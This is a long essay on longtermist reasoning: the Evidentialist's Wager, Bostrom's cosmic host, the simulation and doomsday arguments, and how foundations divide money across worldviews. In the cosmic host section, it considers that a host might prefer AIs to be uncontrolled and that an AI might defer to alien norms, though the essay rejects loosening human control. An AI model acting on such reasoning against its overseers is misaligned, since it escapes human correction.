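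There might also be agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. If they outnumbered the agents who choose as we do, evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, although the stakes would still be high. Oesterheld doubts that such agents are common, partly because the members of a large group can't all do the opposite of one another. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always make the same choice.

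The wager appeals only to people who care about strangers helped by other strangers, and it can become fanatical. A 1 percent credence in evidential decision theory is not tiny, and acting on it is no more unusual than buying insurance. But with enough correlated agents, the same reasoning applies at a credence of one in a trillion, and on one way of comparing infinite worlds, it applies at any credence above zero. People who ignore tiny probabilities elsewhere should accept the wager only if they find the theory reasonably plausible.

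### Bostrom's cosmic host

If distant agents can influence us through our reasoning about them, very powerful ones might have the most influence. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks a "cosmic host" probably exists: one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or a god. Its members might have developed shared norms by interacting or by predicting one another's choices.

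The host could affect places it doesn't control. Its members might model how we behave and use that to decide how to treat things we care about elsewhere in the universe, which would give us a selfish reason to follow their norms. Bostrom also offers moral reasons. A guest should generally follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd. And if there are moral truths, beings far more capable than we are may know more of them.

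Bostrom concludes that we should try to build AI that becomes a good cosmic citizen. Such a system would respect the host's norms, cooperate widely and claim only a modest share of resources for its own projects. Focusing only on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might be wrong as well as unwise. The host might also want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and apply them here. Bostrom therefore tentatively thinks the host would disfavour delays that make us less likely ever to build it. This gives him a further reason to prefer a leading developer's voluntary pause to a government ban.

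It is less clear whether the host would want AI to share human values. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be easy to satisfy and make a good neighbour. If AIs that escape human control usually want as much as they can get, the host may prefer that we keep control. But if uncontrolled AIs all wanted the same thing, and most of the host had arisen from uncontrolled AIs, it might prefer that ours be uncontrolled too.

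We have no direct evidence of what any cosmic host wants. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences and about how similarly they would think. A developer who gave weight to the host's norms would be asking an AI to defer to beings nobody has observed, possibly at the expense of people who exist. The possibility of a host seems a good reason to want advanced AI to be cooperative and modest, which is valuable even if no host exists, but a poor reason to hurry or to loosen human control.

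### Those who stop here

Causal decision theorists don't take this step unless they accept the wager. They can keep every earlier conclusion, because the case for preventing extinction or astronomical suffering relies on what our actions cause.

Some people accept evidential reasoning but doubt the correlations. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the example with two billion agents, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once your choice is more than three times as informative about agents who share your values as about those who don't. Oesterheld replies that agents can reason about decisions in the same way but want entirely different things. That is possible, but values may influence whether an agent finds an argument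 for compromise convincing, and we can't observe distant agents' choices to check.

You can also infer less about other people from a choice you make for unusual reasons. Voting out of duty may give you evidence about the many others who feel the same way, but voting because of an argument about evidential decision theory gives you evidence mostly about the few people who find that argument persuasive. An enormous universe might still contain many such people, but we don't know how many have values that differ from ours or what they would consider cooperation.

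Others are persuaded but change their behavior little. Carlsmith rejects causal decision theory, but he suspects that any attempt to influence the whole universe with our current understanding would look misguided in hindsight, even if the theory behind it proved correct. He advises against doing things that look foolish by ordinary standards. This advice rules out little of what Oesterheld recommends, because there are good everyday reasons for most of it.

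ECL has also lost some support where it once attracted most interest. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an essay drafted in 2023, responds to researchers on astronomical suffering who had argued that ECL should change which problems they work on. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor supported some of the main research on ECL, but according to CLR's *Overview* of that work, it "is not currently one of our research priorities".

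## What changes if we may be living in a simulation?

Some beings who reason as we do may be running on computers, and we could be among them. Taking this possibility seriously adds three premises: that computers can run conscious minds, that advanced civilisations would simulate early history many times, and that each of us should reason as if picked at random from everyone with evidence like ours. This can weaken the case for putting the far future first, because a simulated world may have no long future to protect.

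### Bostrom's argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that simulating every thought in human history would take between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, enough to simulate that history a million times over. The simulators could save computation by leaving out the inside of the Earth, simulating the stars only roughly and editing the brain of anyone who noticed a flaw.

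Write *f*<sub>P</sub> for the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach technological maturity, *f*<sub>I</sub> for the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and *N* for the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

*f*<sub>sim</sub> = *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* / (*f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* + 1).

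If one civilisation in 100 matures, one in 100 of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, the fraction is 100/101, or 99 percent. Since *N* could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation is interested in running such simulations.
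3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the third claim is true, we should be almost certain that we live in a simulation. Bostrom compares this to judging whether you carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 90 percent of people carry it and you have never had a test, you should be 90 percent confident that you carry it.

The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many early inhabitants as those that don't. In Carlsmith's counterexample, one civilisation of 10 people simulates its history 1,000 times, and another of a billion people runs no simulations. The formula implies that more than 99 percent of all these people are simulated, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000.

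Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three possibilities is true. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent. For a longtermist, the best possibility is that mature civilisations don't simulate their ancestors, since humanity could then still have a vast future. But this would require nearly all such civilisations to lose interest in these simulations or enforce a ban on them.

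### Carlsmith's limit on what we can believe

A common objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. Bostrom's estimates rely on physics and brain science as we observe them. If we live in a simulation, we have never observed the world outside it, so we know little about its computers. Critics also ask why we should trust our science about computers while doubting that the stars are real.

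Carlsmith avoids the objection by dropping the estimates. In his version, we cannot give much credence to a world where most people in our apparent position live in simulations but we don't. Suppose you have a 20 percent credence in a world with 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one. Your credence that you live in that world *and* are unsimulated can be at most a millionth of 20 percent, or 1 in 5 million. This assumes the rest of your evidence is equally likely whether you are simulated or not.

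He imagines a scientist who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the scientist's current experiences. A sign warns that the button does nothing if the person pressing it is already in a simulation. It would be strange for the scientist to press the button while feeling sure of being the original, and almost as strange if the copies were slightly imperfect and saw different specks of light.

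So a person who starts out 20 percent confident that the world is full of simulations, but almost certain that they aren't simulated themselves, has to change something. Carlsmith considers several ways to do this.

| Response | Credence that most people like us are simulated | Credence that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that we would probably be simulated in such a world | 20 percent | About 20 percent |
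| Stop believing that such a world is likely | Almost none | Almost none |
| Keep the 20 percent on the assumption that we are unsimulated | Almost 100 percent | Almost 100 percent |

The second response is like the scientist deciding that the button must be broken, because otherwise the scientist would probably be a simulation. The third follows if, as Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation expectation*, we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 1 percent chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one. Being simulated in such a world must then be a billion times as likely as being unsimulated in it, and so 10 million times as likely as being unsimulated at all.

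Carlsmith replies that we can lower the 1 percent instead, since whoever chose that figure hadn't yet considered the simulation argument. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how far to lower the figure, and he doesn't know which credences we should end up with.

### Why seeming to be early counts as evidence

If 10<sup>24</sup> people will eventually live, we are among the first 100 billion or so, which is true of only one person in 10 trillion. Some people find this too great a coincidence and suspect either that history will be short or that we are not really living at its beginning.

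The doomsday argument supports the suspicion that history will be short. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra explained it with a story in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 numbered boxes or 10 billion, each with a person inside. You wake up in a box, step outside and see that it is number 3. What you should conclude depends on which of two rules you use.

| Rule | Before you see the number | After you see a 3 |
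|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption | Even odds | A billion to one in favour of 10 boxes |
| Self-indication assumption | A billion to one in favour of 10 billion boxes | Even odds |

Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of whatever population exists. Your chance of seeing a 3 is 1 in 10 if there are 10 boxes but 1 in 10 billion if there are 10 billion, so seeing it strongly favours the smaller population. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence already favours the larger population, because it has more people you could be. Seeing the 3 then returns the two population sizes to even odds.

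If self-sampling is sound, a small chance of an enormous future no longer outweighs everything else in the longtermist's calculation. Suppose you start with a 99 percent credence that a trillion people will ever live and a 1 percent credence that 10<sup>24</sup> will. Once you account for how early you live, the 1 percent falls to about 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>, so the larger future adds only about 10 billion lives to the expected total. Replacing 10<sup>24</sup> with 10<sup>45</sup> makes no difference, because your credence falls in proportion to the increase in population.

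But the rule has bizarre consequences. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you firmly intend to create a vast number of people if it doesn't swerve. Under self-sampling, you should expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise you would be surprisingly early in history. To apply the rule, you also have to decide who belongs to the population you are sampled from, and Carlsmith thinks there is no good way to decide this.

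Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument but leads to extreme confidence that populations are large. A person who follows it could be certain that the universe is infinite, whatever astronomers discovered. Cotra told her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that by this reasoning he should believe the world is tiled with copies of him having the same conversation. She still leans towards self-indication, partly because it gives a normal answer about the boxes. Carlsmith also prefers it, but he is wary of applying it to the real world because nobody knows how to use it in an infinite universe.

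Self-indication, which favours worlds with many people like us, may also predict a kind of doomsday. We see no aliens, so at least one step between lifeless matter and settling space must be very hard. More beings reach our stage if the hard step comes after it, so self-indication suggests the danger is still ahead.

The simulation argument offers a different explanation for our apparent position: we live in a later civilisation's recreation of its past or of a world like it. Cotra is drawn to this partly because she finds it suspicious that so much value seems to be available. It would also explain why we see no aliens, since the night sky would be a simulated backdrop. Bostrom points out that his argument needs a weaker assumption than the doomsday argument does. The doomsday argument treats us as a random sample from a group that includes people in the distant future, even though we know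 we don't live then. His own principle applies only when we can't tell which group we belong to.

### Tomasik's case for helping sooner

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik argues that the possibility that we live in a simulation makes near-term help more important than longtermists assume. For example, there might be one real Earth and 999 short-lived simulations of it, each with a copy of the same donor. If the donors each give $4,000 to a health charity, they save 1,000 children, 999 of them simulated. If they each give the money to a project for the distant future instead, 999 of the donations achieve nothing, because the simulations end too soon. A long-run project that looked a million times better than the charity would therefore be only 1,000 times better.

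One might expect a larger future to restore the advantage, but a larger future can also run more simulations. Let *E* be the amount of experience on one Earth in the near term, *N* the amount in an average civilisation's future, and *F* the share of *N* that consists of simulated worlds at our stage. There are then *FN*/*E* simulated Earths for each real one. Helping in the near term affects *E* + *FN* in total, while long-run work affects *N*, so the long-run advantage is

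*N* / (*E* + *FN*) = 1 / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

The table assumes that *F* is one in a million.

| Size of the future compared with the near term | Advantage of long-run work |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 999 times |
| 1 million times | 500,000 times |
| 1 trillion times | About 1 million times |
| 10<sup>30</sup> times | About 1 million times |

If a future civilisation spends a fraction *F* of its resources on such simulations, the future is at most 1/*F* times as important as the present, however large it is. In an example of Cotra's, *F* is 0.1 percent, so the future is at most 1,000 times as important.

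Tomasik then multiplies the advantage by 10,000 because some future experiences might be extremely intense, and divides it by 1,000 because the distant future is harder to affect reliably. With *F* at one in a million, long-run work comes out 10 million times as important as near-term help. He expects long-run work to remain more important after further analysis, though by much less than its most enthusiastic supporters believe.

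The inputs are guesses, and other guesses can reverse the result. If future experiences are no more intense than ours, reliably affecting them is a million times harder, and *F* is one in 10,000, then near-term help is 100 times as important.

Tomasik gets the same formula by counting only one person's effects and multiplying the value of long-run work by the chance that this person lives on a real Earth. The formula therefore doesn't depend on adding up what all the copies achieve, a form of the reasoning about correlated choices that causal decision theorists reject. The two methods give different answers when we are unsure whether anyone runs such simulations. Someone who counts only their own effects, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they live in a simulation, should reduce the value of long-run work by about a fifth. That reduction hardly matters if the work looked trillions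 of times better than the alternative. But for someone who counts all the copies, the limit applies even if they doubt that such simulations exist. If they give the simulations a 1 percent chance of existing, the limit in the table rises only from 1 million to 100 million. Self-indication has a similar effect, because it favours worlds with more people in our position.

Tomasik's argument also assumes that most simulations are short. This is plausible, since simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least as large, and a civilisation can run many short simulations with the computing power that one long simulation needs. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a simulation that covers a single party, with other people added only if a guest walks out into the street. A guest who donated to a malaria charity would save nobody, because the people the charity helps would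 not be in the simulation. Tomasik therefore counts only simulations that include most of the people and animals on Earth.

### Doubts about the premises

Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. If that assumption is false, we can't be living in a simulation, because we are conscious.

A longtermist who denies that people uploaded into computers would be conscious escapes the simulation argument but also loses much of the reason to expect a vast future. Cotra looked for the most conservative assumptions under which humanity settles space and becomes much safer from extinction. She found it hard to defend a version with biological humans, who would need planets they could make habitable and huge ships that dust and debris could destroy. Her most defensible version relied on uploaded people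 instead.

Others doubt the choice of comparison group. Even if we seem typical of people living before technological maturity, our lives could contain clues about whether we are simulated. If simulators mostly want entertainment, for example, a dull life suggests that you are not in a simulation. Carlsmith replies that such a clue may be too weak to outweigh the number of simulated people. If they outnumber others by a billion to one, and your dull life is a million times more likely outside a simulation, the odds are still 1,000 to one that you are simulated.

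It is also unclear how different from us simulated beings can be and still give us reason to suspect that we are simulated. Suppose a trustworthy-seeming government announces that it will never simulate humans, only a billion civilisations of squid people. You have hands, so you are not one of the squid people. Carlsmith suspects that you should still worry about being simulated, because some other species might have simulated humans whose governments make the same announcement. He admits that this is counterintuitive and doesn't know where such reasoning stops.

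Wiblin and colleagues asked him for reasons to doubt the whole argument, and he gave two. First, it is unclear what "most people like us" means in an infinite universe, just as nobody can assign the same positive probability to each of infinitely many numbered rooms. Second, similar reasoning suggests that we might be Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly by chance out of randomly moving matter. He refuses to believe that he is one, and if he is right to refuse, the simulation argument may contain a mistake that nobody has found.

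### What Cotra and Carlsmith do about it

Cotra studied these arguments for Open Philanthropy but gave up the project because she didn't want to do the work needed to publish it. She still expected to spend most of her effort on existential risk. Wiblin stopped at about the same point because he couldn't see how further analysis would change what he did.

She would still like others to work on the question, partly because it might affect the aims of AI safety. If someone is simulating us for a purpose, we might ask whether AI should serve our goals or theirs. But nobody has evidence of what simulators would want, so this is a poor reason to change how anyone builds AI now.

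Carlsmith finds the argument for the limit on our credences convincing, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that his gut reaction is still "This is bullshit." He complains that otherwise rigorous people lower their standards when they speculate about simulations. His usual advice is to help humanity become wiser and leave the hardest questions to later generations. He acknowledges that this advice may fail here, because if we live in a short simulation, there may be no later generations.

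## Where have people and institutions stopped in practice?

Cotra and Carlsmith found the simulation argument hard to dismiss, but neither stopped working on AI because of it. By 2024 Cotra was leading Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, according to a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Believing a conclusion, researching it and spending money on it are separate commitments. For example, someone can think that insects probably feel pain, pay a scientist to investigate, and still give nearly all their donations to malaria charities.

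### Dividing a foundation's money

Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give away, and its staff disagreed about how far to follow the arguments. In 2021 it divided most of its giving among three "worldviews", each a mix of moral commitments, factual beliefs and working habits. One gave priority to people living now and in the next few generations, another included animals, and the third focused on the long-term future.

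The teams also worked differently. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the near-termists tried to be the best utilitarian economists they could, and the longtermists the best utilitarian philosophers. The near-termists compared hundreds of possible causes by how many lives a dollar would improve. The longtermists had chosen fields where perhaps ten people worked, so they spent most of their effort persuading others that the work was reasonable to do at all.

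Cotra described three ways to divide the money. In the simplest, a donor estimates on a common scale how much good a dollar can do under each worldview, multiplies each estimate by their credence in that worldview, and funds the worldview with the highest score. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strong the case for it is under a given moral theory.

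The table applies this rule to a budget of $1 billion. The credences and the figure for animals are invented. The figure for future generations comes from the earlier estimate in which 10<sup>14</sup> future lives are at stake.

| Worldview | Credence | Good per dollar if it is right (health charity = 1) | Credence × good | Money if stakes decide | Money if credence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
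| People alive now | 60 percent | 1 | 0.6 | None | $600 million |
| Animals | 30 percent | 100 | 30 | None | $300 million |
| Future generations | 10 percent | 4,000 | 400 | $1 billion | $100 million |

If the foundation weighs each worldview's stakes along with its credence, the whole budget goes to a worldview it considers 90 percent likely to be wrong. Animals would get the money only if the credence in that worldview fell below 0.75 percent. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, the credence would have to fall below one in a trillion. The Evidentialist's Wager uses the same method to hedge between decision theories, so a theory with a low credence can dominate there too.

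Cotra thought diminishing returns explained why longtermists fund work on pandemics as well as AI, but not why they would ever fund malaria nets. The best projects in any field eventually run out, so returns fall as spending grows. But in the example, returns to longtermist spending would have to fall 13-fold before the next dollar went to animals, and more than 600-fold before it went to global health. Cotra put the future at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, and longtermists can always save their money until a better opportunity appears.

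Dividing the money by credence keeps one worldview from taking over the budget, because a worldview's share doesn't grow when its advocates claim that more is at stake. But the donor then ignores the stakes even when they are real. If the longtermists in the example are right, every dollar that goes to global health does a 4,000th of the good it could have done.

### Fairness agreements

In Cotra's third method, the stakes affect how the money is divided but don't fully determine it. The method treats the worldviews as people who each receive a third of the money before they know what the world is like. They could agree in advance to give up money in worlds where they had little use for it, in return for more in worlds where they needed it badly. For example, the animal worldview would give up its share if it turned out that no non-human animals existed.

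Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to turn out high or low, and longtermists and near-termists have $300 million each. Each dollar the longtermists spend does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. The longtermists promise to pay the near-termists $200 million if the risk is low, and the near-termists promise to pay them the same amount if it is high. The longtermists' expected good rises from 1,650 million units to 2,550 million, while the near-termists still expect to have $300 million on average. A small extra payment from the longtermists would leave both sides better off.

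It is hard to decide what each worldview's supporters would have expected before they learned the facts. Factory farms contain a horrifying amount of suffering, but it may not be more than someone should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The future could contain a vast number of stars, but there might have been infinitely many. Cotra said that if the parties had bargained at the beginning of time, longtermists would have given up their influence in almost every possible universe to gain more in the very largest. Our universe would probably be one of those in which they had agreed to take almost nothing.

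Her favourite solution, a more modest one, was for the foundation to ask what its own staff and those of GiveWell, from which it grew, had expected in about 2010. If they were surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, chickens should get more money. Her interviewer pointed out that this is arbitrary, but it responds to evidence about which problems are unusually bad or unusually easy to solve. She suggested combining all three methods and allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through such agreements.

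None of these methods determines which worldviews to include. Open Philanthropy left out the view that charity begins at home because it wanted to help people impartially. Cotra was tempted to include economic growth and, less seriously, the repair of democratic institutions. She also wanted variety because the foundation was testing whether careful, quantitative philanthropy could work at all, and it might never find out if it spent everything on preventing rare catastrophes.

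### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, still funds a range of causes, even though some of its staff accept arguments that would send all of its money to one. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and it has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

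The growth in AI funding didn't require anyone to become a longtermist. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, used to doubt that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, but he changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected. The foundation also launched two funds in 2025, one of them to promote growth in poorer countries, so the worldview that Cotra found tempting in 2021 now receives some funding.

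Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, and shifts money when it doesn't. It applies this test within causes but only "sometimes across" them. Applying it to every worldview would require a common scale, which could let one worldview take the whole budget.

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would stop funding a handful of small areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision. Good Ventures' leaders felt that they had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. They acknowledged that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities.

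The cuts mainly affected work on behalf of unusual beneficiaries. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reports that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money to help wild animals. The forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that the research group Rethink Priorities also lost funding for its work on farmed invertebrates. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the group's insect research through 2026. Good Ventures also declined to pay for research on whether digital minds could have moral status, but had reversed that decision by October 2025.

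The funders had limited time and didn't want to be responsible for grants they only half believed in. No new argument had shown that shrimp or digital minds don't matter. The funders' reasons are weak evidence that a cause is unimportant, but fairly good grounds for leaving it to another donor, provided there is one. When one funder supplies most of the money in a field, there often isn't. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes a major effort to work with other donors, which could reduce this dependence on a single funder.

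Other funders are more specialised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 percent of its 2025 grants to AI and about 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million in 2025, and its AI team helped start a field studying digital sentience, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Rethink Priorities has launched a Cross-Cause Fund for donors who would rather not choose between causes. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* describes it as the first fund to divide donations among global health, animals and catastrophic risks.

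By contrast, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had long advised people on many causes, decided in 2025 to put its new effort into helping the arrival of advanced AI go well, while keeping its older advice available. Its main reason was that it thought such AI might arrive soon, which would also matter to someone who cares only about people alive now.

Much less money goes to the later steps. The $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise for 2026 is about 0.25% of what Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety in 2025.

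### What people say they would do

Most people have never heard of these arguments, but many already worry about extinction. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but people said it would have to be about 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority.

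This is puzzling if one simply multiplies probability by deaths, because a 5 percent chance that 8 billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The participants may have doubted that society could do much about the risk, or felt that it must also meet other obligations. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change these priorities. People tend to judge extinction uniquely bad when it would mean losing a utopia, but otherwise they focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

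Effective altruists go further, though less far than their reputation suggests. In a 2024 survey, about 1,850 of them rated causes. Around 70 percent put AI risk at or near the top, and about as many put global health there. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave about 37 percent to helping people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes and 24 percent to helping animals in the near term. Some respondents gave nothing to a given group of causes and a few gave it everything, so the averages don't mean that everyone wants an even split.

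Respondents also said how far they agreed with several of the ideas behind the steps.

| Idea | Average response |
|---|---|
| Supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact | Some agreement |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | Neutral, with respondents divided into two camps |
| Being roughly neutral about risk, even if one may achieve nothing | Neutral |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds | Mild disagreement |
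| Ants are more than 10 percent likely to have experiences such as pain | Some agreement |

Between 2022 and 2024, AI rose in priority while agreement with longtermism fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. That fits the idea that people can worry about AI without being longtermists. Still, respondents who gave AI a higher priority were more likely to put the long-term future first. More committed members gave longtermist causes 39 percent of resources, compared with 30 percent among less committed members. This could be because people change their minds as they learn more, or because those who dislike longtermism leave.

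### Alexander's safeword and Carlsmith's higher bar

Scott Alexander faced a version of the swamping problem in 2015. Animals are so numerous that they seem to matter either not at all or more than everything else. A budget balanced between animals and other causes would make sense only if an animal's moral weight happened to fall within a narrow range, and there was no reason to expect that. Alexander decided to "safeword out", like a player who stops a game at once by saying a word agreed on in advance. He worried that this left him with a series of unprincipled exceptions.

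A safeword lets people refuse to act on a clever bad argument without first finding the mistake in it. But it also lets them refuse to act on good arguments, as a slave owner could have done with the abolitionists' arguments. Alexander's method is therefore much safer to use against arguments for doing something terrible than against arguments merely for taking a neglected group seriously.

Carlsmith's rule is that an idea needs far more support before he acts on it than before he explores it, which leaves the argument open. In the meantime, his "wisdom longtermism" aims to help humanity become wiser. This is more constructive than a safeword, and it lets him write a thesis about infinite worlds without reorganising his life around them. But it puts the long-term future ahead of many present needs, and it relies on later generations becoming wiser.

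### Chappell's committee

In June 2026 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell tried to give Alexander's refusal a more principled basis. He first argues that people should feel free not to act on their moral beliefs. In his view, students reason badly about charity and eating meat because they feel they must defend what they already do, and they would think more honestly if they could admit that they fell short and put the matter on a moral to-do list. Descartes took a similar precaution by keeping his ordinary conduct fixed while he doubted everything else.

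For decisions about money and careers, Chappell defends worldview diversification. A donor imagines a committee of agents, each representing one credible worldview, and gives each agent resources roughly in proportion to that worldview's credibility. One agent might focus on shrimp welfare, another on the distant future, and a third on the most reliable ways of helping people today. Moral theories guide the agents rather than guiding the donor directly. Even if a worldview with a credence of one in a million got a seat, it would receive about $1,000 of a $1 billion budget however much value it promised, whereas under expected choiceworthiness it could receive the whole budget.

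Chappell thinks an ideal reasoner might do better by maximising, but people make mistakes in long calculations, and their gut reactions may contain information that the calculations leave out. Conventional opinion is also risky to rely on, since people once widely accepted slavery and now widely accept factory farming. Chappell therefore argues that moderate uncertainty supports giving neglected causes some resources, because giving nothing to shrimp or future generations requires extreme confidence that they don't matter.

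This seems the best general policy that anyone has offered, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Chappell admits that dividing money by credence alone is somewhat arbitrary, and sees no clear way to account for the stakes without reintroducing swamping. The donor also has to decide which outlooks to include. One reader asked how many agents a busy person could manage, and Chappell suggested separating only those goals that conflict in principle. Three might be enough: reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and backing long shots with a high potential impact.

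It is also unclear who should diversify. Chappell says an individual may reasonably give everything to one neglected cause, because this makes society's spending more balanced. By that reasoning, even Coefficient Giving could specialise, since $1 billion is only about 0.001 percent of the world's annual output. But if it did, many people and animals would lose their largest donor, and other donors might not replace it.

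Dividing the budget also can't stop an agent from doing harm with its share. Chappell would discuss some arguments without acting on them, including those for double-or-nothing bets with the world, theft for charity and political violence. These arguments close off options, while an argument for helping shrimp adds one. Sam Bankman-Fried, who told Cowen in an interview that he would take the double-or-nothing bet, went to prison for misusing his customers' deposits.

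Chappell argues that rejecting consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, would not be enough to prevent such behaviour, because most of its opponents also allow people to break moral rules when enough is at stake. Here the stakes are supposed to be enormous. Chappell relies instead on the empirical claim that people who break important rules for the greater good have nearly always miscalculated. People considering breaking such a rule can ask whether common sense would recognise their case as an exception, as it does when someone lies to a murderer about where the victim is hiding.

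### Those who go further

Vasco Grilo is unusual in letting such calculations determine which charities he recommends. He first recommended the Shrimp Welfare Project. Then he included soil nematodes in his calculations and concluded that charities that save human lives did more good, because people need farmland and farmland seemed to support fewer nematodes. Having fewer nematodes is better only if their lives are bad, and Grilo was not very confident that they are.

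By one of his estimates, a dollar given to a particular global health fund prevents about 5 billion years of nematode life. If a year of that life is a billionth as bad as a year of human misery, each dollar prevents the equivalent of five years of misery, while a good health charity spends about $100 to add a year of healthy life. The effect on nematodes would then account for nearly all of the donation's value, and a donor who thought nematodes' lives were good would have to count the same effect as a disaster.

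Bentham's Bulldog responded in November 2025 that nobody who reasons like this has grounds for stopping at worms. Besides atoms and eternal punishment, the essay discusses minds within minds. If you lost one neuron, the rest of your brain would still be conscious, so perhaps those other neurons already form a mind. If every large enough combination of neurons forms a mind, a human brain contains about 2<sup>86 billion</sup> minds, and an elephant, with three times as many neurons, matters far more than all of humanity.

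Grilo objected that on this theory one extra neuron would double a person's welfare. A thousand extra neurons would multiply it by 10<sup>301</sup> while barely raising the person's energy use. Bentham's Bulldog asked why anyone should be 99.9999 percent sure that this was false. Grilo replied that people can't choose a formula with astronomical stakes and then guess its probability separately, because the more extreme the formula, the less likely it is to be true. He illustrated this with a bell curve on which the probability falls much faster than the stakes rise. The principle is sound, but the result depends on which curve is used, as it did in Thorstad's argument about long-term effects.

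Bentham's Bulldog recommends longtermism as the response to these possibilities, because later generations could do more about any of them. If atoms have feelings, our descendants can find out how to please them. If God grants eternal life, more future people means more infinitely good lives. Carlsmith makes a similar case for a wiser civilisation, but as a way to cope with confusion, whereas Bentham's Bulldog also relies on the size of the stakes. He suggests that a dollar given to a longtermist organisation might make possible about 10<sup>30</sup> additional lives.

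In the replies, Jim Buhler pointed out that longtermism leaves open which beings matter, so it only moves the problem into the future. Someone who cares about minds within brains still has to show that preventing extinction is good for those minds. This is close to titotal's objection. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, argued that someone who lets unlikely but astronomical outcomes dominate should try to reduce extinction risk specifically in the scenarios where astronomical value is possible, which might require quite different projects from reducing extinction risk in general.

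Ian Turner doubted that we know how to make the future better, and gave AI as an example of a field where people with good intentions may have made things worse. Grilo made a related point about MacAskill's comparison of humanity to a five-month-old baby. A newborn who wanted the best possible life could do nothing that other newborns don't already do, so knowing that the years ahead are important isn't enough to make a plan. Humanity can plan better than a newborn, but Grilo doubted that it could foresee effects on a civilisation as large as the one the essay describes.

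Grilo has since become very uncertain whether more farmland increases or decreases the number of nematodes, so he no longer knows whether saving a human life helps or harms them. He now recommends donating to Rethink Priorities for research on soil animals and microorganisms.
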